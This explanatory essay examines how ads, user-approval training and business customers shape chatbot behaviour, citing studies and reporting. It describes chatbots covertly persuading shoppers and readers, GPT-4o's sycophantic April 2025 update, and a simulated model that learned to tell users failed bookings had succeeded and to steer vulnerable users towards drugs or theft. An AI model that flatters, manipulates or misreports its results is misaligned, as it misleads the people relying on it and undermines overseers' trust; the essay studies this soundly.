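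Li then told Sol to ask about the sponsored product's main strength but not its rival's. Suppose one pair of headphones is very comfortable, another has much better sound, and their batteries are equally good. If the model asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, a shopper who cares most about sound may truthfully answer "comfort" and get the wrong pair. These questions raised the sponsored product's share from 40% to 70%. They left the simulated shopper worse off in 12 of the 40 cases and better off in none. Sol may resist a mild commercial hint better than older models do, but the two results are hard to compare because asking a question is a very different task from recommending a flight.

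### What persuasion does to people's choices

A biased recommendation matters less if people ignore it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose an ebook to keep. They randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

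| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

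The detection score is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias.

Putting sponsored books first in a chat did not significantly change how often people chose them compared with search. The large effect came from telling the model to persuade, which is good evidence for keeping ads out of the model's replies. Labels did much less to protect people, since the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% in the share choosing sponsored books was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books had sponsors but didn't recognise the chatbot's arguments as part of the promotion.

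The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but playing down the others seems to have mattered more. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the link may not be causal. The five models didn't differ significantly, so Claude's relative restraint in the flight test didn't carry over to this one. Here the models were directly ordered to persuade, and steering someone towards another book is less harmful than doubling their fare.

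This experiment measured influence better than harm. Because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, the sponsored books were probably about as good as the rest. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as willing as the others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.2 points among people who had used search. Only about a third had kept their book to begin with, so the drop was roughly one in seven of them. A company caught steering its users could lose a good deal of their trust.

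### Designs for ads inside an answer

Economists and computer scientists have proposed several auctions for placing ads inside generated text. In some, advertisers bid on each token or passage as the model writes. Suppose a hotel chain's model gives the next word an 80% chance of being "hotel" and a hostel company's model gives it 20%. If the hotel chain bids three times as much and the auction averages the two probabilities, weighted by bid, the chance becomes 65%. In other designs, advertisers bid on whole replies. These methods can fit an ad closely to its context, but many require the model to run repeatedly, which is slow and expensive. Advertisers may also see users' private questions, and the generated text can contain false claims about a product.

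To avoid these problems, *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model finish its answer before the platform inserts labelled, pre-checked ads into gaps between passages. Advertisers bid on broad subjects, and the platform estimates how well each subject fits each gap. If a gap in a travel plan is 70% about transport and 30% about hotels, a car-rental firm that bids $2 for transport and $0.20 for hotels values the gap at $1.46 (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.2). A hotel chain that bids $0.10 for transport and $3 for hotels values it at $0.97, so the car-rental firm wins.

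This design keeps the original sentences intact but interrupts them with ads. In the researchers' small 2025 survey of 48 people, 65% considered ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% considered them acceptable.

Where an ad appears also affects how people feel about it. For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 18,576 judgments on answers that differed only in the position of an ad. People disliked ads at the front. When an ad had no label, they preferred it late in the answer but thought they'd be more likely to click one at the end. With a label, the end was best on both measures. Labelling therefore removed the conflict between what readers preferred and what advertisers wanted, at least for stated preferences, since the researchers didn't observe real clicks. ChatGPT's ads are close to this arrangement, since they are labelled and appear below the answer.

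### Influence with no ad to label

A commercial instruction can change an answer without adding an ad. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) distinguishes four levels of influence: a model can mention a product, frame a subject in a way that favours certain products, steer the user towards an action, or gradually shape the user's preferences. Users can miss even mentions, and the paper cites an earlier study in which 49% of users failed to detect ads woven into a chatbot's replies.

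Framing is even harder to detect. If supplement makers paid for emphasis, someone who asks why they are always tired might get an accurate answer that dwells on vitamin deficiencies and barely mentions sleep. No sentence in the answer is an ad that could be labelled, and the user can't see what the model left out.

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between the probability of an outcome with the commercial instruction and its probability without it. If 40% of replies about tiredness recommend supplements with the instruction and 25% do without it, the influence is 15 points. About 150 replies from each version would usually be enough to detect that difference. The developer could run this test in an afternoon, but an outside auditor normally sees only the version that users get, and so can't tell whether a 40% rate reflects payment or what the model learned from the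 web.

Auditors also need to check more than the final recommendation. In Li's study, an AI judge that didn't know the sponsor reviewed 20 conversations in which the model had asked the shopper a one-sided question. The judge found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, although five were clearly worse for the shopper. It noticed a problem only when asked whether the question had covered the main trade-off.

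When auditors have no other version of a model to compare against, they can sometimes use an outside standard. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products for tasks such as coding and mathematics, and compared the rankings with benchmark scores. On average, the models placed their own makers' products 0.2 positions higher than the scores justified, and OpenAI's models showed the strongest bias. The effect is small, equal to moving up one place in every fifth ranking. It could come from training data that covers a company's own products unusually well, or from benchmarks that miss real strengths. But a developer earns money when its model recommends its own products, and a promise to keep advertisers out of the answers doesn't address that incentive.

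## How user approval and retention shape model behaviour

A developer can have a reason to bias its model's answers even without a sponsor or a product of its own to promote. It earns more when people like the answers and come back, and people often like hearing that they are right. In April 2025, when ChatGPT had no ads, OpenAI released an update to it so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days.

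### From revenue to behaviour

Suppose a company tracks how many users return, tests new versions of its model on some of them, and trains the model on their ratings. If users reward flattery, all three practices favour a more flattering model, even if nobody at the company wants one.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company began to focus on usage after ChatGPT's launch. In early 2023, it hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that some colleagues couldn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important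 measure.

| Step | Evidence at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The company needs more people to use and pay for ChatGPT | Documented in its finances and in reports of its internal goals |
| It measures how many users return | Documented by Turley's own account |
| It compares versions of a model by users' ratings and patterns of use | Documented in its description of its tests |
| It trains models on users' ratings | Documented in its account of the April 2025 update |
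| Users reward flattering answers | OpenAI says that they sometimes do, and experiments support this |
| Managers choose a more flattering version because it will earn more | Inferred |

Only the last step requires anyone to put revenue ahead of users knowingly. The others could produce a sycophantic model without it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, when 500 million people used the product each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trained updates to the model by first fine-tuning it on good example answers, written by people or existing models. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These signals included accuracy, safety and whether users liked the answer.

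The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in the weight given to user ratings can reverse what a model learns. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.72. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.71. The two tie at 20%.

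The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

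OpenAI also asks experienced staff to chat with each new model, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed these few subjective impressions against the fact that users liked the update, and chose to release it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Employees told the New York Times that the winning version, known internally as HH, had stood out in the A/B test partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning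 than it has acknowledged.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one person jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, it said the idea had potential. OpenAI found more serious problems, such as answers that fuelled anger or urged people to act on impulse. On Sunday night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

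OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but someone can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that flatters them. The problem also arose even though OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already told them not to flatter users, as Fortune pointed out.

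The rollback also fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March that Altman had included when he complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the model's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI deserves credit for the quick reversal. It also suggests that competition for users somewhat limits flattery, because obvious flattery annoys people. But a model that flattered more subtly could get the same good ratings without the complaints.

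### Usage targets after the rollback

OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when users like the model. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to give more weight to what expert testers notice. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional ideas. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

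Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one goal in the accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting people choose a friendlier personality for the model.

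In his "code red" memo in December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that OpenAI had used such signals to train GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices, a method it called "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way didn't get much better at science or reasoning in internal tests, but users liked them. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

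A company can win users with faster and more accurate answers, so these targets don't show that OpenAI wanted more flattery. OpenAI missed its internal goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Techmeme's *OpenAI missed an internal goal of reaching 1B weekly active ChatGPT users*. It describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and argues that people return because ChatGPT is useful, which is surely true of most users. But a count of returning users doesn't distinguish those who return because the chatbot is useful from those who return because it agrees with them.

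OpenAI has also retired a model that some users loved. It announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, despite protests from users who had already persuaded it to bring the model back once. By then, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. The decision probably cost OpenAI little revenue, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if most users preferred the more flattering model.

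### How people respond to flattery

OpenAI's A/B test can't show whether flattery itself made people return, because HH differed from the previous version in several ways. Researchers have isolated the effect of flattery by telling a model either to take the user's side or not to.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

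Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either defended them or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people had an eight-round conversation with a version of GPT-4o about a conflict from their own lives.

| Difference between the flattering and critical versions | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
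|---|---|---|
| Rating of the answer's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −10% |

So people preferred the model that made them less likely to repair the relationship. They also described the flattering model as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one, which suggests that many didn't recognize the flattery.

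The size of the preference is less certain. In the second experiment, the researchers told the critical version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so a balanced adviser might have done much better. They also asked people to predict whether they would use the model again, but didn't observe whether they did.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to chat briefly with unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o and choose one to continue with. Including the neutral version, which presented several perspectives without taking sides, made the comparison fairer. People chose the flattering version 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best,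 but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

A company that used this choice as its test would therefore pick the flattering version. The same researchers found small negative effects over a longer period. They assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging version, or to no AI at all. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about questionable decisions, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. At the end, people with the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version. Their preference for advice from friends and family over advice from the AI was also 0.37 points smaller.

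These effects are modest, and participants spent no less time with other people. The study doesn't show whether flattery keeps customers, because participants got a bonus for completing all 12 sessions.

The wording of the question also affects what users seem to want. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people answering personal questions preferred a model's original replies when asked for their immediate preference. When asked to consider self-discovery as well, they chose alternative replies more often, although not significantly more than half the time. A thumbs-up button probably records something close to the immediate preference.

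A model might be able to please users without agreeing with them. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argue that some sycophancy tests penalize ordinary good manners, such as acknowledging another person's view before disagreeing with it. They found a way to make models considerably more receptive without making them defer more on substance. Nobody has yet shown that users reward receptiveness as much as agreement, but if they do, the conflict between retention and honesty is smaller than the experiments on flattery suggest.

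### What models learn from approval

Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a model directly on users' ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

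The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In therapy-like chats, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In a booking task, users couldn't see whether a booking had failed and disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that failed bookings had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users easy to exploit, describing them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize these users and encourage harmful behaviour with them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Such a model could easily look like an improvement in an A/B test, because the 2% would rate it more highly and everyone else would notice no difference.

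The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful advice but made the model look better on standard tests. Using a second model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

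This was a simulation with a small, now old model, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad advice. It shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real users give it. Still, even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries convert to 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Neither figure shows that the chatbot caused the problem.

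Approval is not the only source of sycophancy, and may not be the main one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studied three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. It measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, or validated the user in personal matters. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they would be after training on people's preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In SmolLM3, for example, sycophancy in personal matters rose from 41% to 77% during fine-tuning, then fell to 74% during preference training.

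These results contradict the common view that preference training is the primary cause of sycophancy. There is also evidence for that view. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

Yang and colleagues' findings don't rule out that OpenAI's thumbs-up signal contributed to the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update. The three models are small, and their developers trained them on fixed datasets instead of live ratings from hundreds of millions of customers. Developers also often use existing models to write fine-tuning examples, which may pass on the effects of those models' earlier training on approval. But a company that stopped training on ratings and changed nothing else would probably still have a sycophantic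 model.

One of the three models, OLMo 3, comes from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, which doesn't depend on subscribers or ads. It still echoed users' opinions in 94% of cases by the end of training. Commercial incentives therefore can't explain all sycophancy. They have more influence on whether a company works to remove sycophancy or releases an update that increases it because users approve.

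### The incentive under each revenue model

How much a developer gains from keeping people talking depends on how it charges. Take a user who sends m messages a month, each of which costs x to answer. The developer's monthly surplus is:

- m(r − x) with advertising, where r is the ad revenue per message
- S − mx with a flat subscription at price S
- m(u − x) with usage-based pricing, where u is the price per message

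With advertising, an extra message is profitable as long as the revenue it brings in (r) is greater than the cost of answering it (x). At the pre-holiday rate of $1.82 a year, a free user who asks one question a day brings in half a cent per question. At OpenAI's prices, a typical text question to GPT-6 Luna costs less than a tenth of a cent. Extra text chats are therefore probably worth encouraging, although the tenth question in an evening may bring in less than the first.

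A flat subscription, by contrast, gives the company a reason to discourage use, because each extra message adds cost but no revenue. But the company keeps earning the fee only if the customer renews. Suppose a $20 subscriber costs $5 a month to serve and 8% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber then stays for 12.5 months and earns the company $187.50 after serving costs. If a more agreeable model cuts cancellations to 6% but increases use enough to raise the monthly cost to $7, the average subscriber stays for 16.7 months and earns the company about $217. At the 6% cancellation rate, the company comes out ahead as long as the monthly cost stays below $8.75.

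A subscription business has a reason to discourage very long chats, because they cost more to run. Flattery may not add to those costs, since an agreeable answer needn't be longer than an honest one, and the business benefits from an agreeable model that people don't want to give up. Its free tier adds to the incentive, because free users who grow attached to the chatbot are more likely to subscribe.

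Subscriptions don't remove the incentive to increase engagement, though Anthropic is right that ads reward a company for maximizing time spent. When OpenAI released HH, set its 5% target and asked for better use of user signals, ChatGPT had subscriptions and no ads. During its "code red", OpenAI even delayed advertising to improve the product that people subscribed to. OpenAI also needed investors who valued growth and was already planning to sell ads, so its behaviour can't be attributed to subscriptions alone. Still, the case shows that a chatbot company can try to bring users back before it earns anything from advertisers.

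Under usage-based pricing, a provider earns more from every extra token, including those in needlessly long answers. Business customers see the bill and can object, which limits the problem when the customer is also the person reading the answer, but less so when a business resells the model to consumers. Replika, an app that lets people create chatbot friends, used OpenAI's models through the API in 2020. Many users fell in love with their companions, and some were distraught when Replika began charging for erotic messages. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. OpenAI gave up usage revenue in this case, after some of its researchers had objected, but in October 2025 it announced that it would allow erotic conversations for adults in ChatGPT.

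A company's incentive to increase use matters more if heavy use is harmful. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't establish that heavy use caused these outcomes. Still, a company trying to increase daily use should check whether its heaviest users are doing well.

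### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They coordinated the suits and share the same lawyers, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had brought similar claims in June. Private plaintiffs have filed dozens of other suits, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that British Columbia sued in September.

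The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say the chatbot has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase use and build dependency.

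OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate safeguards. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter guardrails. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry rather than a single company.

The public evidence supports some of these allegations better than others. OpenAI has admitted that the April 2025 update was sycophantic and that it released the update despite testers' doubts. After the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital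 and three died. Their investigation was journalistic, and a court would still have to decide what part the chatbot played in each case.

The evidence that OpenAI deliberately made people dependent is much weaker. Employees describe managers who trusted favourable numbers over colleagues' warnings, which is different from planning to create dependency. The states might not need to prove such a plan to win, since their main charge concerns what OpenAI told the public about safety.

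The suits could change the company's incentives even if the motive remains in dispute. *Eight States Sue OpenAI* reports that the states' approach has already won $942 million from Meta, and Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, describes an $18 billion Meta settlement over children's safety. Even the smaller sum is nearly half of what ChatGPT's ads would earn in a year at the pre-holiday rate. A developer that expected penalties that large would have a financial reason to reject a model version that users liked but that harmed a few of them.

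## What business and government customers reward

People who chat for advice or pleasure mostly judge a model by whether they like its answers. A company that uses the same model to process insurance claims can count the mistakes and work out what they cost. This gives businesses good reason to pay for accuracy, but no reason to pay for protecting anyone else. Anthropic is probably the best company to study, since businesses and developers provide about four-fifths of its revenue and its October 2026 prospectus describes these customers in some detail.

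### Metered bills and a few large accounts

Individual subscribers pay a flat fee, while business customers mostly pay by the token. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model on general sale, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. That is a fifth less than the previous version (Cornelißen, 2026, *Fable 5.2 billiger, Claude Data kommt ungefragt*).

Customers on metered contracts can often cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic offers them lower prices if they commit to a minimum spend over several years. But in June 2026 it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than two months of sales at the following quarter's rate.

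A few of these accounts are very large. According to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026), two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 no customer exceeded 10%, but the top five together accounted for about 25%. That is roughly $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each. It would take about nine million people on a $20 monthly plan to bring in as much as one of these customers did over the same months. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google also handled nearly half of Anthropic's sales. Losing one of these companies would hurt Anthropic far more than losing a single subscriber, so it has to listen when one of them objects to a safeguard.

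Much of the money comes from programming. In June, PitchBook (2026) put revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at $2.5 billion a year and the company's share of the business market for AI coding at 54%. Other companies also build coding tools on Claude. QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026) cites a report by The Information that some investors suspect the two 12% customers were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both also offer rival models, so if the investors are right, Anthropic's largest customers could move work elsewhere quite easily.

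Price matters to these buyers too. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* quotes a chief executive who calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential", and reports a consultant's story of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. This price pressure works against any safeguard that makes the model slower or more expensive.

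### Safety that customers want

Large companies can test a model on their own past work before they sign a contract. Suppose an insurer processes 10,000 claims a day, each with 5,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. At Fable 5.2's prices, that costs $600 a day. If each wrong decision costs the insurer $50, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% saves $5,000 a day, over eight times the token bill. The insurer would pay a lot for the more accurate model, and a friendlier tone wouldn't make up for a higher error rate.

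Companies also want a model that resists misuse when they would be the victims. A thief who steals an employee's login can use the company's Claude account to run up its bill or attack its systems. Companies care about confidentiality too, because a leak of client records can bring lawsuits and fines.

Legal liability gives companies a reason to care about some harm to other people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. An airline that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes will look for a more accurate chatbot.

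A reputation for safety can therefore help a developer win customers, which makes its motives harder to judge. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who see the company's warnings as marketing. In April 2026 Anthropic said Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly, and two months later it released Fable, a version with guardrails. But a company that really needed two months to build the guardrails would be expected to do the same.

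### Harm to other people

Customers generally pay for safety that benefits them. Suppose that in a year a safeguard saves the customer b, causes the customer losses of h through delays, refusals and paperwork, and prevents harm of e to everyone else. Ignoring the developer's own costs, the safeguard is worth having if b + e > h, but the customer wants it only if b > h.

For example, suppose a monitoring system saves a bank $50,000 a year in expected losses, costs it $80,000 in extra compliance work and prevents $500,000 of expected harm to others. The bank will turn it down, even though the total benefit is $470,000 greater than the cost. The bank would accept a better design that cut the compliance work to $30,000. It would also accept the original system if a law made it pay for a tenth of the harm to others, because the system would then save it $100,000.

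Liability works less well for very large disasters, because a company that would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone has too little reason to prevent the harm it couldn't pay for. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) complains that the filing has little about the risks to the public. This is partly because the filing's legal purpose is to tell investors what might hurt them.

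Customers may want less safety in several respects, the simplest being fewer refusals. At its launch, Fable could block questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and send them to an older model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives Anthropic's estimate that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That is a small nuisance for most companies but a large one for a security firm that looks for vulnerabilities all day. Anthropic's partial solution is to let organisations that pass a verification programme use Claude Mythos, which shares Fable's underlying model but has fewer safeguards.

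Companies also save the most money when an agent works without a person checking each step. Ten minutes of a $100-an-hour engineer's time spent approving an agent's plan costs as much as 400,000 tokens of Fable 5.2's output. A company has a strong reason to keep the check if the agent might delete the company's own database, but a weaker one if it might damage someone else's. Anthropic tells investors that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale".

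### Claude Fable and the 30-day rule

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and required customers to let it keep every prompt and answer for 30 days. Until then, many businesses had used Claude under zero data retention agreements, in which the provider discards requests instead of storing them. The new rule applied on every platform that offered the model and, according to Forrester, overrode those agreements.

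Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Spying and extortion campaigns can also spread over many sessions. Anthropic promised that its employees would read conversations only if its systems flagged potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing, and that it would log all access.

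Many regulated companies understood the argument but found the condition hard to accept, because they would have had to tell their own clients that Anthropic held data about them, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage. Some also face limits on who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for storing data "for a meaningful period of time" but did not explain why that period had to be 30 days.

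Twelve weeks after the launch, Anthropic announced a replacement it had designed with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes how companies can store the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software still scans the records for serious misuse, but it sends alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack, so Anthropic also had a competitor's offer to match.

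The title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Thirty-day retention was still the default for Fable 5.2 in November, according to Cornelißen. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that customers could keep the records on their own servers.

It's hard to say how much the original rule cost Anthropic in sales. Mowshowitz notes that the prospectus discusses Fable's retention problem, and he lists it among the likely reasons for a poor third quarter, but he doesn't put a figure on it. Revenue grew 47% that quarter, down from 144% in the previous one. Each percentage point of growth was worth about $116 million, so losing five points to the rule would have cost roughly as much as that quarter's price cuts and discounts.

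But the slowdown has several other explanations. Mowshowitz mentions disappointing Claude Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. The government also interfered with sales of Fable in June, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. JetStream's *AI Advisory* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it had to disable the model for every customer in order to comply.

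The new design fits the general rule. Customers accepted monitoring that could catch a thief using their accounts, once it no longer required them to hand over their records. The protection for outsiders is weaker. If an employee of a chemical company asks Claude for help with a weapon, the alert now goes to the employer, which might call the police or might keep quiet to avoid a scandal.

Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention until the new system was ready. It had just argued that effective detection requires stored data, so for part of the autumn it accepted a gap in its safeguard to satisfy large customers. The risk may have been small, because the customers were mostly well-known companies with their own security staff.

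Free users and individual subscribers had no such choice. Anthropic was already keeping their chats for safety purposes, and they have no representatives to negotiate with the company. Because people who pay little or nothing had less bargaining power, more of the safeguard stayed in place for them, but they had less privacy.

### Customers who break the rules

Some customers pay for uses that Anthropic forbids. They provided an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic doesn't identify these customers, and a violation can be less serious than a cyberattack. Anthropic expanded its enforcement in August and September and warns that this could reduce revenue.

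The general rule doesn't explain this decision well. Customers who follow the rules gain little when Anthropic removes those who don't, and the ones it removes stop paying. Anthropic may be acting on its mission, or it may fear lawsuits and regulators. It gets paid before it detects a violation, so a developer that cared only about the next quarter would have a reason not to look hard for violations. The estimate may change as Anthropic's monitoring improves.

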